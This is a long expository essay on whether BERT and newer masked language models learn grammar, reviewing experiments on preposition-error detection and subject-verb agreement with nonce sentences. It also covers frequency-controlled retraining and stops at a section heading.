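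Oddballness does not help with "sunny", because within one blank a less probable word never gets a lower score than a more probable one. *Masked Language Model による系列確率に基づく文法誤り検出* (土肥, 須藤 and 中村, 2022) uses a measure that does help. The method hides each word in turn and compares its probability with the average for the same word in a large collection of correct sentences. In the invented table, "in" is 5.9 bits above its average in the faulty sentence, while "sunny" is slightly below its average. With BERT and no labelled errors, the method reached an F0.5 of 41.55 on FCE, just above the 41.1 of a simple BiLSTM network that other researchers had trained on labelled errors. Its main weakness was precision.

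Fully fine-tuned BERT has an F0.5 of about 58 on the same essays, calculated from its precision and recall. Improbability could thus account for much of a BERT detector's performance on learners' writing, but apparently not all of it.

The gap may well be smaller on the planted errors. Graliński and colleagues suspect that their method raises false alarms on learners' essays because learners often write correct but unidiomatic phrases. *New York Times* sentences contain few of those. The planted prepositions were also random, so many of the errors look like "\*discussed at the matter", which is surely less probable than the "\*discussed about the matter" that learners write. Nagata and colleagues did not run a surprisal detector on these sentences, so nobody knows how well it would do.

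The surprisal explanation is testable. If the detector relied on improbability, it should miss more errors before pronouns than before full noun phrases. In "We discussed ___ it", for example, hardly any single word fits the blank, so "about" may get a fairly high probability because it has few competitors.

### Telling one type of error from another

The best reply to the surprisal explanation is that the detector also had to name the type of each planted error. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) observe in *How is BERT surprised?* that a probability shows how anomalous a word is in its context but not what is wrong with it. A detector that used only surprisal could not choose among five error labels.

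But it might choose quite well if it also used the place of the improbable word. The planted errors differ in where they occur:

| Error type | Possible cue |
|---|---|
| Prepositional infinitive | "for" directly before the basic form of a verb |
| Subject verb | the basic form of a verb where a subject should be, often at the start |
| Preposition + subject | an improbable preposition, often at the start |
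| Transitive verb + preposition | an improbable preposition after a verb |
| Intransitive verb + object | an improbable noun phrase directly after a verb |

BERT's input includes the position of every token, so a detector can tell directly whether a word is at the start. To tell whether a word comes after a verb, it has to recognise verbs, since they can occur almost anywhere. Position alone cannot supply the labels, but position and a rough sense of which words are verbs could supply most of them. This explanation still requires BERT to have something like the category "verb", but not the category "transitive verb", which the new verbs were meant to test.

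An error also affects how well BERT predicts the words around it. Yin and colleagues took pairs of sentences from the NUCLE essays that differed in one word, which was wrong in one version and corrected in the other. They hid each nearby word in turn and measured how much the error lowered BERT's probability for it. When "these" replaced "this" in "the financial burden of this group of people", the probability of "group" fell by 0.41 and that of "burden" by only 0.01. Wrong determiners mostly affected the words after them, and agreement errors mostly affected the words before the verb. A detector could use such patterns to tell types of error apart. They might also help with "\*agree it", where no word is superfluous but the words on either side of the missing word fit together badly.

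A detector that relied on surprisal could still be relying on grammar indirectly, because BERT's probabilities evidently respond to something close to grammatical links, at least in examples like "energy produced by a nuclear reactor". When "the" replaced "a" in that phrase, the same measurements showed the largest fall, 0.42, on "reactor", the noun two words away that the article belongs to. "Nuclear" fell by 0.31, and "produced" and "by" hardly changed.

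Li and colleagues looked for different kinds of anomaly inside the network. They ran 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus through BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a related model, and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors at each layer. The surprisal of a word at a layer is then the negative logarithm of the density at its vector:

*G* = −log *p*(*y* | *μ*, *Σ*)

Here *y* is the vector, and *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the fitted distribution. In the lower layers, *G* mostly reflected how rare a word was, and this effect weakened in the higher layers.

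In BERT, only wrong word forms, as in "\*The cats won't eating the food", stood out at the intermediate layers. Errors of meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway", did not. For the test set with the laughing plane, BERT's output probabilities favoured the sensible word in every pair, while the internal measure did no better than chance. The network handles the two kinds of error differently, even though its output probabilities are low for both, and fine-tuning could use that difference to label errors. An inserted preposition belongs to neither kind, so it is unclear how the network would handle "\*visited in Atlanta". Li and colleagues do not equate the division with grammar versus meaning, because in RoBERTa one set of meaning errors ("The pilot amazed the airplane") stood out as early as the wrong word forms did.

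### Separate facts about each verb

If BERT gives "in" a low probability after "visited", its weights must contain some information about what follows that verb. 木村 and colleagues are probably right that the detector needs information about the class of each verb. But the weights could store this separately for each verb, with one fact about what follows "visit", another about "reach" and a third about "obey". Fine-tuning would then need to add only one general rule, to flag a preposition that does not suit its verb.

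The item-specific account predicts that a detector will succeed on verbs it saw in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. Mita and Yanaka (2021), in *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, left pretrained models out of their experiments because nobody could tell which patterns such a model had already seen.

They trained a Transformer, the kind of network that BERT is built on, from scratch to correct faulty sentences. A small artificial grammar with 15 words in each class produced some of the data, 50,000 sentence pairs for each of five error types. The rest was about two million pairs of learners' sentences and their corrections. In the "known" setting, the test sentences needed corrections that had occurred in training, such as "run" to "runs". In the "unknown" setting, they needed corrections that had not, such as "smile" to "smiles", although the words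 themselves had appeared in training. The table gives the F0.5 scores for correction.

| Error type | Artificial, known | Artificial, unknown | Real, known | Real, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 99.61 | 46.05 | 87.84 | 6.28 |
| Verb form | 99.17 | 56.93 | 86.36 | 6.28 |
| Word order | 99.09 | 84.00 | 74.89 | 9.25 |
| Word formation ("quick" for "quickly") | 98.44 | 29.35 | 87.77 | 3.83 |
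| Noun number | 97.47 | 65.55 | 83.75 | 12.49 |

Correction got much worse on unknown pairs, though least for word order errors, which the network can fix by moving words without producing a new form. But when Mita and Yanaka counted any change at the right place as a success, the network detected all five types of unseen error in the artificial sentences.

A network without pretraining can therefore detect errors it has not met before, at least in very simple sentences, so detecting such errors does not by itself show that BERT learned grammar in pretraining. Nagata and colleagues objected that those errors were too easy to locate, but the same may be true of the errors they planted themselves.

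The experiment also shows that detecting an error requires much less than correcting it, since the network could find an incorrect verb and still fail to produce the right form. It seems to have learned corrections partly word by word. Its F0.5 on "smile" rose from 44.16 to 48.14 after one training example with that verb and to 58.77 after two, whereas a network that had learned the agreement rule would not need to see "smile" corrected.

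Davis and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the new-verb test on frozen BERT. They trained a linear probe on sentences from Wikipedia's edit history to flag verbs that disagreed with their subjects, and tested it on sentences with 12 verbs other than "to be". In one condition, they removed every sentence containing any of the 12 from the probe's training set. With 1,936 training sentences, this lowered the probe's F1 by at most about 0.05, and only at layers 8 to 10. With 7,744 or 15,488 sentences, removing them generally made no difference.

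The probe could not have changed BERT's weights, so whatever let it handle the missing verbs was already in BERT after pretraining. This is better evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, which might have taught BERT something new. But the 12 verbs were still familiar to BERT, and Davis and colleagues expect the probe would do worse on verbs that were rare in the pretraining text. They also caution that their experiments do not show how BERT encodes the error.

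### Verbs with similar meanings

The effects of fine-tuning might also spread between verbs with similar meanings. Some of the test verbs are similar in meaning to training verbs, as with "attend" and "visit" or "discuss" and "consider". If the vectors of "attended" and "visited" lie close together, fine-tuning that makes the detector flag a preposition after one will tend to make it flag a preposition after the other.

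The intransitive verbs fit this idea too. "Graduate", "listen" and "worry" are not obviously similar to the training verbs "agree", "belong", "disagree" and "relate", and the detector learned this type of error most slowly. But the short list of training verbs explains the slow learning equally well, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Similarity in meaning cannot fully explain a detector's success, though, because verbs with similar meanings, such as "visit" and "go", can belong to different classes. A detector that relied on meaning would wrongly flag "went to Atlanta", which would lower its precision. The detector needs to compare verbs by use, so that "visit" lies near "attend" and away from "go" because of the words that follow it. This explanation is much harder to rule out, since it is what the exemplar account proposes. On that account, "transitive verb"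 would be only a name for a region of BERT's vector space.

### Cues in the planted errors

No sentence had more than one planted error, and the training sets, as Nagata and colleagues describe them, contained only sentences with an error. Only one in six test sentences was correct. A detector could therefore do well by marking the most likely error in every sentence, without deciding whether the sentence contained one at all. If it always found the right place and type when there was an error, it would score 1,000 hits and 200 false alarms on the 1,200 test sentences, for a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

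Deciding whether a sentence is grammatical is the hard part for a detector based on probabilities. *LM-Critic* (2021), which presents a method for judging grammaticality with a language model, reports that calling a sentence grammatical whenever its probability exceeds a fixed threshold does not work in practice. The planted errors only require a detector to pick the oddest word in a sentence, which needs no threshold, so their design happens to favour the surprisal explanation. That design could be another reason why the detectors did so much worse on real essays.

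BERT can detect errors without this cue, at least in agreement. Davis and colleagues also trained their probes only on sentences with an error, but half of their test sentences were correct. A probe that flagged the verb being tested in every sentence, whether or not it was wrong, would have had a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The probe on BERT's last layer, trained on learners' essays, reached an F1 of 0.89.

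Davis and colleagues also found that their probes' success varied with the training data and the type of sentence. The same layer reached only 0.73 when they trained the probe on Wikipedia edits instead of essays, and probes on RoBERTa did worse on sentences with relative clauses than on simple ones. They take these results as support for the view that BERT relies on rough heuristics for agreement. They also noticed that their probes never flagged a noun. In "\*The authors laughs", either the noun or the verb could be the mistake, but the training labels always marked the verb, so the probes may have learned to label only verbs. A detector trained on planted errors could learn similar habits from its labels.

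The program also inserted the same five prepositions in the training and test sentences. "Visited in" did not appear as a pair in fine-tuning, but the detector had already seen "in" flagged after other verbs, as in "\*mention in". The experiment therefore tests the detector on new verbs but not on new prepositions, as in "\*visited on Atlanta" or "\*reached from the summit". The random choice also produced some phrases that are not clearly wrong, since Americans say they "visited with" a friend.

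### A missing comparison

In the preprint and both 2022 papers, Nagata and colleagues plot scores on the planted errors only for fully fine-tuned BERT. They report results for the BiLSTM and frozen BERT on learners' essays, but not on the planted errors, which test the claim about new verbs. These scores therefore don't show how much of the detector's success comes from pretraining and how much from the simplicity of the errors.

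Mita and Yanaka's network had 50,000 artificial sentence pairs for each error type, while BERT needed only 16 sentences of each type to do well on most of them. It is hard to believe that a network without pretraining could learn all this from 80 sentences, so pretraining surely contributed something. But a sense of which words are improbable, together with separate facts about each verb, would be enough to explain why BERT needed so few examples.

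An error detector's score also has to be judged against simple baselines. Davis and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that flags every verb as wrong. This rule uses no knowledge of agreement, yet its F1 is 0.67 on single-verb sentences, half of which are correct, and 0.43 over the whole test set. The best GPT-2 probe scored 0.48, barely above the rule, while the BERT probes were clearly better. Larger next-word models have since done far better than GPT-2 on related tests with whole sentences. For the planted errors, BERT's score could be compared with that of a rule that flags any of the five prepositions directly after a verb.

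### Controls for a decisive test

A version of the experiment that could decide between these explanations would need several things that the original lacks:

- A surprisal detector built on the same BERT and scored on the same sentences. It should compare each word with that word's usual probability, as 土肥 and colleagues do, and a second version should pick the most improbable place in each sentence.
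- Test sentences in which probability and grammar disagree, such as errors with a likely preposition ("\*discussed about the plan") and correct sentences with an unlikely one.
- Pairs of verbs that mean nearly the same but differ in class. The detector should flag "\*reached in Atlanta" and pass "arrived in Atlanta", and likewise for "discuss" and "talk", or "obey" and "comply".
- Prepositions that never appear in the training errors.
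- Correct sentences in the training set, at something like the rate found in real essays, along with some sentences that contain two errors.
- The BiLSTM, frozen BERT and a copy of BERT with random starting weights, each trained on the same ten training sets, as well as the simple rule that flags prepositions after verbs.
- More test verbs, and a separate score for each. Seven transitive verbs share 200 test sentences, and common ones such as "reach" and "consider" probably account for most of them. If BERT stores facts verb by verb, its scores should fall for rare verbs.
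- Verbs whose history in pretraining the experimenters control. They could pretrain a new copy of BERT on text from which they had removed most uses of a verb, or teach an existing model an invented one. Without this, even a detector that passed every other test on the list might be using what it had read about each verb.

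## Choosing singular or plural verbs in meaningless sentences

Agreement tests involve no fine-tuning, so they measure only what BERT learned in pretraining. The experimenter hides the verb in a sentence such as "The section ___ nothing" and compares the probabilities of its two present-tense forms. BERT passes if

P("adds" | The section ___ nothing) > P("add" | The section ___ nothing)

Accuracy is the share of sentences that BERT passes, and guessing gives 50%.

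The singular and plural forms of a verb mean the same thing, but the meaning of the rest of the sentence can still help a model choose between them. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model may prefer "bark" to "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. It could learn this preference from seeing "dogs" and "bark" together, without working out which noun is the subject.

### Removing the help from meaning

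Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, devised a way to remove this help. They took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with grammatical structure, and replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. They left words such as "the" and "for" in place. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Researchers call these nonce sentences. The paper's title alludes to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's 1957 example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence.

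At least three words separated each verb from the word it had to agree with. Some sentences also contained an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". People sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with the attractor.

Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs, which work like the BiLSTM but read only from left to right, to predict the next word. In English, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonce versions. The accuracy of a simpler model based on counts of strings of up to five words fell from 63.4% to 43.4%, so stored phrases did not help with the nonce sentences. In Italian, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.5%, and that of Italian speakers choosing between the same two forms fell from 94.5% to 88.4%.

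Replacing words at random makes it unlikely that a subject and its verb appeared together in the training text. Most of the subject-verb pairs in the meaningless sentences are therefore probably new, but Gulordava and colleagues did not check this, so some may not be.

### BERT's scores on natural and nonce sentences

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran these tests on the original BERT models a few months after their release. The LSTMs had seen only the words before the verb, but BERT also saw the words after it, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

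Goldberg first used almost 30,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which every noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor. BERT-base and BERT-large chose the right verb form in 96 or 97% of them, whether there was one attractor or four. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would have got all these sentences wrong. But BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so it may have included these sentences.

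On the English nonce sentences, BERT-base scored 83% and BERT-large 80%. If a model reliably picks the right verb in some sentences and picks at random in the rest, a score of 83% means that it is reliable on about two thirds of the sentences. Goldberg took the result as a sign of "real syntactic generalization".

The nonce test had only 383 pairs, of which 311 contained no attractor, 63 contained one and 9 contained two. BERT-base scored 81% on the pairs with one attractor, but because there were so few, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues also came from only 41 originals, of two kinds. One kind joins two verbs, as in "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Because "stays" is singular, BERT can choose "finds" to match it without identifying the subject.

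Goldberg also excluded sentences with "is" or "are", because a noun after the verb can reveal the answer, as in "The cats are good hunters". The test leaves out verbs whose singular or plural form is not a single token in BERT's vocabulary, since BERT cannot predict such a form in one blank. In the Wikipedia sentences, this second rule removed 108 verb forms, including "inhabit", "disagree" and "specialize", which Nagata and colleagues used in their planted errors. The test therefore covers only fairly common verbs.

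Within these limits, the nonce result counts against the extreme item-specific account. BERT must link "adds" with singular nouns in general, because it chooses the right form far more often than chance for random combinations. The link can't come from spelling, because "add" and "adds" are separate vocabulary items and BERT does not see their letters. The result is much weaker evidence that BERT can find the subject, since most of the sentences had no attractor to mislead it.

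### Comparing all nouns at once

When a test compares two forms of one word, the result can still depend on how common each form is. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, reduced this effect by comparing every word of the right part of speech. They hid the noun instead of the verb, as in "The ___ to the door are on the table", and counted BERT as correct if it gave a higher average probability to nouns that agreed with the verb than to those that didn't. They compared an average of 1,468 words per example.

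They did this for 26 languages with nearly a million examples. Besides subjects and verbs, they tested nouns with determiners ("these keys") and with two kinds of adjective, which must match the noun in number and gender in languages such as French. They used the English BERT for English and a multilingual version for the other languages. BERT was right in 94.3% of cases overall and in more than 90% for each type of agreement. Its accuracy was above 90% in most languages and above 60% in all of them. Accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the two words grew, and more sharply when the sentence contained several nouns of a different number or gender.

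These scores probably make BERT look better than it is. About 71% of the examples involve a determiner or an adjective attached to the noun, which is usually close to it. Bacon and Regier themselves note that other words often reveal the answer. In the French phrase *les clés cassées* ("the broken keys"), *les* shows that the noun is plural even when the noun is hidden.

The averages can also hide BERT's reliance on particular words. Suppose BERT gives "keys" a probability of 0.5 because keys often go with doors. That one word can lift the average for plural nouns above the average for singular nouns, even if BERT prefers the singular form of every other noun. Both memory and meaning could have had this effect, since the sentences were natural.

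### Sentence structures that make BERT depend on particular words

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, used nonsense sentences with much more tightly controlled structure. They took nine templates from Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) and generated 10,000 nonsense sentences from each, half with singular verbs and half with plural verbs. They then compared BERT-base's accuracy on these sentences with its accuracy on Marvin and Linzen's meaningful ones.

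In the table, the tested verb is in bold. The scores on meaningful sentences are Goldberg's for the same templates, and the last column gives the effect that Lasri and colleagues found when they made sentences meaningless.

| Structure | Example | BERT-base, meaningful | Effect of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The boy **laughs** | 100% | small drop |
| Two joined verbs | The boy smiles and **laughs** | 89% | small drop |
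| Inside an object relative clause | The mouse that the cats **chase** runs | 95% | small drop |
| The same without "that" | The mouse the cats **chase** runs | 79% | small drop |
| After a verb such as "know" | The boy knows the girls **play** | 83% | large drop, unless "that" follows "knows" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The plate near the glasses **breaks** | 85% | close to chance |
| Across a subject relative clause | The cat that chases the mice **runs** | 84% | close to chance |
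| Across an object relative clause | The mouse that the cats chase **runs** | 89% | close to chance |
| The same without "that" | The mouse the cats chase **runs** | 86% | close to chance |

Only the four structures at the bottom have an attractor. BERT could handle them when the sentences made sense but not when the words were random. BERT seems to have trouble with "The boy knows the girls play" because "the girls" could be the object of "knows" until the next verb. It did well again when "that" was added, as in "knows that the girls".

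Matching the verb to the nearest noun would explain most of BERT's successes but not its failures. A model that did this would score close to 0% on the structures with an attractor, whereas BERT scores around 50%. This suggests that the subject and the attractor influence BERT's choice about equally when meaning doesn't help.

Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in Wikipedia sentences with the same structures. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject made little difference. BERT's performance dropped most when they replaced the verb or words near it, including words in the relative clause that have no grammatical bearing on the main verb. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on Marvin and Linzen's, which are meaningful but were not in its pretraining text. Lasri and colleagues conclude that some of BERT's apparent skill at agreement comes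 from memorised word sequences.

Some of the test sentences may contain agreement mistakes, since two of the nine nonsense examples printed in the paper do. One gives "flows" as the correct verb for "The bombings that the tune picks", and another contains "the cage examine". If these mistakes were also in the test data, they would have lowered the scores for sentences with object relative clauses. They would not explain the failure on prepositional phrases, where the printed example is correct.

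This result also casts doubt on how much Goldberg's 83% shows, because most of those nonce sentences had no attractor, and BERT handles such sentences well. The item-specific account explains BERT's failures with attractors better than its successes without them, and the reverse is true of the ideal rule account.

### People reading the same kind of nonsense

A rule that ignores meaning should work equally well on nonsense, but people don't apply it perfectly either. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) showed online volunteers both versions of each sentence, covering the nine structures, and asked them to pick the more correct one. They used 30 meaningful and 30 nonsense sentences for each structure and analysed 270 people's answers.

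People made more mistakes on nonsense sentences than on meaningful ones in every structure except the simplest, and their accuracy tended to drop most in sentences with attractors. BERT's accuracy fell further than theirs in those sentences and in the simplest ones. People's accuracy fell further than BERT's when the verb was inside a relative clause, as with "like" in "The author that the mechanics like smiles". That sentence is hard for a reader to follow, but "like" comes straight after its subject, so BERT can choose the verb from the words next to it.

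The structures that were hard for people were mostly hard for BERT as well. BERT's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in people's accuracy across the nine nonsense structures.

English speakers know the agreement rule and still get some of these sentences wrong, so BERT's mistakes on nonsense don't prove that it lacks a rule. The evidence that BERT depends on particular words is that nonsense lowers its accuracy more than people's, especially with attractors. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each human score is based on only 30 sentences, some with word combinations so strange that people may have given up on them.

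### Limits of a two-way choice

Agreement tests usually offer only a few verbs, which the experimenters choose. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, show how much this can hide. Suppose that a model fills the blank in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" with these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
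|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

A test that uses only "be" gives this model a perfect score, although it gets "exist" wrong. Newman and colleagues therefore propose two other scores. Their equally weighted score is the share of all verbs for which the correct form is more probable, which here is one in two, or 0.5. Their model-weighted score is the share of the probability that falls on correct forms:

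MW = Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

The sums run over all the verbs. Here the score is 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7, the chance that a verb drawn from the model's predictions would agree with the subject. The equally weighted score measures whether the model can apply agreement to any verb, and the model-weighted score measures how often it would get agreement right in practice.

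Newman and colleagues began with 3,562 English verbs and kept those with both forms in the model's vocabulary, which left 980 for the large version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. It scored as follows:

| Sentence type | Usual test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| After a verb such as "know" | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
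| Across an object relative clause | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Agreement sentences from BLiMP | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The usual test overstated how well BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 handle arbitrary verbs. The mistakes were concentrated among verbs to which the model assigned low probability in the sentence. In one relative-clause structure, with all verbs weighted equally, BERT scored above 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, but below 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%.

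In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the model wrongly preferred "like" to "likes". But it correctly gave "meets" a higher probability (0.20) than "meet" (0.048), and it also preferred the correct forms "encounters" and "sees".

The ideal rule account does not predict worse performance on unlikely verbs, since a verb agrees with its subject however unexpected it is. A model that sometimes misjudges a word's number would do worse on unlikely verbs only if it also knew least about those verbs, and Newman and colleagues did not test this. The exemplar account fits the result more easily, because an unlikely verb resembles fewer of the words that BERT has seen in that position. But these comparisons are between two tiny probabilities, so small disturbances can reverse their order, and there were often few verbs at the extremes.

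Accuracy on a two-way choice can also hide a bias towards one form. A model that always prefers plural verbs scores 50% on a balanced test and more on a test with more plural subjects. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses a stricter criterion, under which a model must choose the right verb in both "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and "The farmers near the clerk know many people". A model that always picks the plural scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

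### Scores of newer masked models

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on grammar in transformers such as BERT. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. On BLiMP, the median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement. RoBERTa-large was the best of the models with complete results, and models that read in both directions tended to beat models that predict the next word.

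Many of the newer scores come from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears than the trillions used for large models. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word, won both main tracks in 2024. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks with 10 million words was a model trained only to fill in blanks, which changes which words it hides during training. It scored 71.4% on BLiMP, one point above the comparable baseline in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025).

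Another recent type is the masked diffusion model. BERT's pretraining kept the share of tokens to predict constant, but diffusion training varies it from nearly none to nearly all. The trained model can then write text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*, Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) trained one on 100 million words. It scored 76.9% on BLiMP, against 80.5% for the GPT-BERT baseline.

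BLiMP scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how the researchers turn a model's predictions into a sentence score. On *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test set in the style of BLiMP, a GPT-BERT model that predicted each hidden token from the context on both sides scored 59.8% when the researchers added up the log-probabilities and 72.2% when they then divided the sum by the number of tokens. Hiding only the verb avoids this problem, because only the verb differs and the program scores nothing else.

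None of these BLiMP scores measures performance specifically on unseen combinations. BLiMP generated its sentences from templates, using mostly common words, and did not check them against any model's training text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found that in three quarters of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement pairs, the words that differ each occur at least 512 times in the 100-million-word BabyLM text.

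Algayres and colleagues built a test for the rest of the vocabulary. Because the BabyLM training text is public, they could count how often each word occurs in it and find forms that never occur, such as the plural of a noun that appears only in the singular. A large language model wrote sentences with these words, such as "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze", and a program swapped the nouns to make "\*The strategists analyzes" and "\*The strategist analyze". Each noun appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, so a model cannot score well just by preferring the more common noun. The agreement part of the test also covers reflexive pronouns ("themselves") and determiners ("these").

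The models they tested were trained on either 10 or 100 million words. GPT-BERT was correct on 84 to 87% of the agreement items, averaged over rare and common words. RoBERTa scored about 69% when the agreeing words were close together and only 55 to 59% when a phrase such as "that can be trusted" separated them. Across all the models, accuracy on agreement was about 13 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common after 10 million words of training, and 8 points lower after 100 million.

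At least the best of these models can therefore make a verb agree with a noun form that they never saw in training. This is a stronger test of novelty than nonce sentences, but the tokenizer may help. If it splits "strategists" into "strategist" and "s", the model can recognise the plural from the ending without having seen the word. Algayres and colleagues tested this idea by training next-word models with different tokenizers. The models that processed single letters did best on the grammatical tasks and lost only a little accuracy on rare words. Some of the phrases between subject and verb contain an attractor, such as "documents" in "The archivist that can be relied upon to handle fragile documents takes". The published scores combine phrases with and without attractors, so they do not show how well the newer models ignore attractors when the words are unfamiliar.

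## Retraining BERT on altered text

Researchers can't be sure that a subject-verb pair in a nonce sentence is new to the original BERT, because they can't search its pretraining text. They also can't separate causes that occur together in ordinary text. For example, a common verb form usually also occurs more often than the verb's other form, so if BERT does better on common forms, the reason could be either how often the form occurs or how often it occurs relative to the other form.

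Wei and colleagues solved both problems by pretraining their own copies of BERT on English Wikipedia alone, about 2.3 billion tokens. This let them count how often any two words appeared in the same sentence, and edit the text and train a new copy to see what changed. The copy trained on unedited text did about as well as the public BERT on most of eight standard language tasks and three to four points worse on two, so their findings probably apply to the original model too.

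### Three hypotheses about agreement

Wei and colleagues compared the item-specific account and two versions of the rule account as explanations of how BERT chooses between "adds" and "add". The *idealised rule learner* always identifies a word's number correctly, while the *rule learner with noisy observations* sometimes makes mistakes, so it might treat "run" as a singular verb and write "\*the dog run".

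| Hypothesis | New subject-verb pairs | Rare verbs | Reason for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised rule learner | as good as on seen pairs | as good as on common verbs | makes none |
| Item-specific learner | at chance | worse | has no record of the words together |
| Rule learner with noisy observations | well above chance | worse | misjudges the number of the subject or the verb |

### Pairs that never shared a sentence

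Wei and colleagues ran the agreement test on 23,298 natural sentences from Wikipedia and on a much larger set of nonce sentences than Goldberg had used. For the nonce sentences, they chose 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, such as "the ___ of chaperones ___ a long history", and combined all of them in the singular and the plural:

2 × 200 × 336 × 56 = 7,526,400 sentences

The researchers found the 56 frames by going through 600 Wikipedia sentences and discarding unsuitable ones, including 381 in which another word revealed whether the subject was singular or plural. One of them then took the test on 154 sentences and made one mistake, which suggests that the sentences are grammatical and the answers clear.

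A pair counted as seen if the subject and verb had occurred in the same pretraining sentence at least once. The table shows error rates in percent for BERT and for two simple methods that use only counts from the pretraining text.

| Method | Natural, seen | Natural, new | Nonce, seen | Nonce, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the verb form that is more common overall | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
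| Choose the form that occurred more often with this subject | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

A learner that only memorises pairs has to guess when a pair is new, so it is wrong half the time. BERT was wrong on 8.8% of the new pairs in natural sentences and 17.6% of those in nonce sentences, so it can't have been relying on memorised pairs alone.

BERT still made more mistakes on new pairs than on seen ones, but perhaps not because the pairs were new. Rare verbs are more likely to form new pairs, and BERT does worse on rare verbs whatever the subject. Wei and colleagues later trained models on text in which 60 chosen verbs all had the same frequency, and the gap almost disappeared. When each form of these verbs occurred 10,000 times in the text, the error rate on nonce sentences was 15.4% for seen pairs and 14.5% for new ones. When each form occurred 100 times,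 the rates were 20.9% and 23.7%. BERT seems to gain very little from having seen a particular subject with a particular verb.

It also did fairly well when words came between the subject and the verb, with an error rate of 15.2% in frames with one distracting phrase. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would be wrong about half the time on such frames, because each frame occurs with both singular and plural subjects. Lasri and colleagues had found BERT close to chance on nonsense sentences of this kind. The results may differ because Lasri and colleagues chose the words of the sentence at random, whereas Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and the verb. The familiar words left in the frame can't indicate the subject's number, but they may help BERT identify the subject.

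### How often BERT has to meet a verb

Across the whole verb list, BERT made fewer mistakes on verbs that were common in Wikipedia. To find out whether frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues picked 60 verbs, including "marry", "threaten" and "translate", whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times. They deleted every sentence that contained any of these verbs, then put some back so that each verb occurred exactly *n* times in each form. They trained a new BERT for each of nine values of *n*. The models' overall accuracy at filling in blanks hardly changed, from 59.91% at *n* = 1 to 59.96% at *n* = 10,000.

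The error rates below are for new pairs in nonce sentences.

| Occurrences of each form | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 50.1 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 14.5 |

After one or three occurrences of each verb form, BERT did no better than chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 occurrences, and Wei and Garrette (2021), in *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models*, conclude that BERT needs about 100 examples of a verb to apply the agreement rule to it reliably. In principle, one sentence could be enough, since a reader of "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is a plural verb form.

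BERT did no better with common subject nouns than with rare ones. However, every noun on the list occurred at least 100 times in Wikipedia, so even the rarest may have been common enough for BERT to learn.

### When one form outnumbers the other

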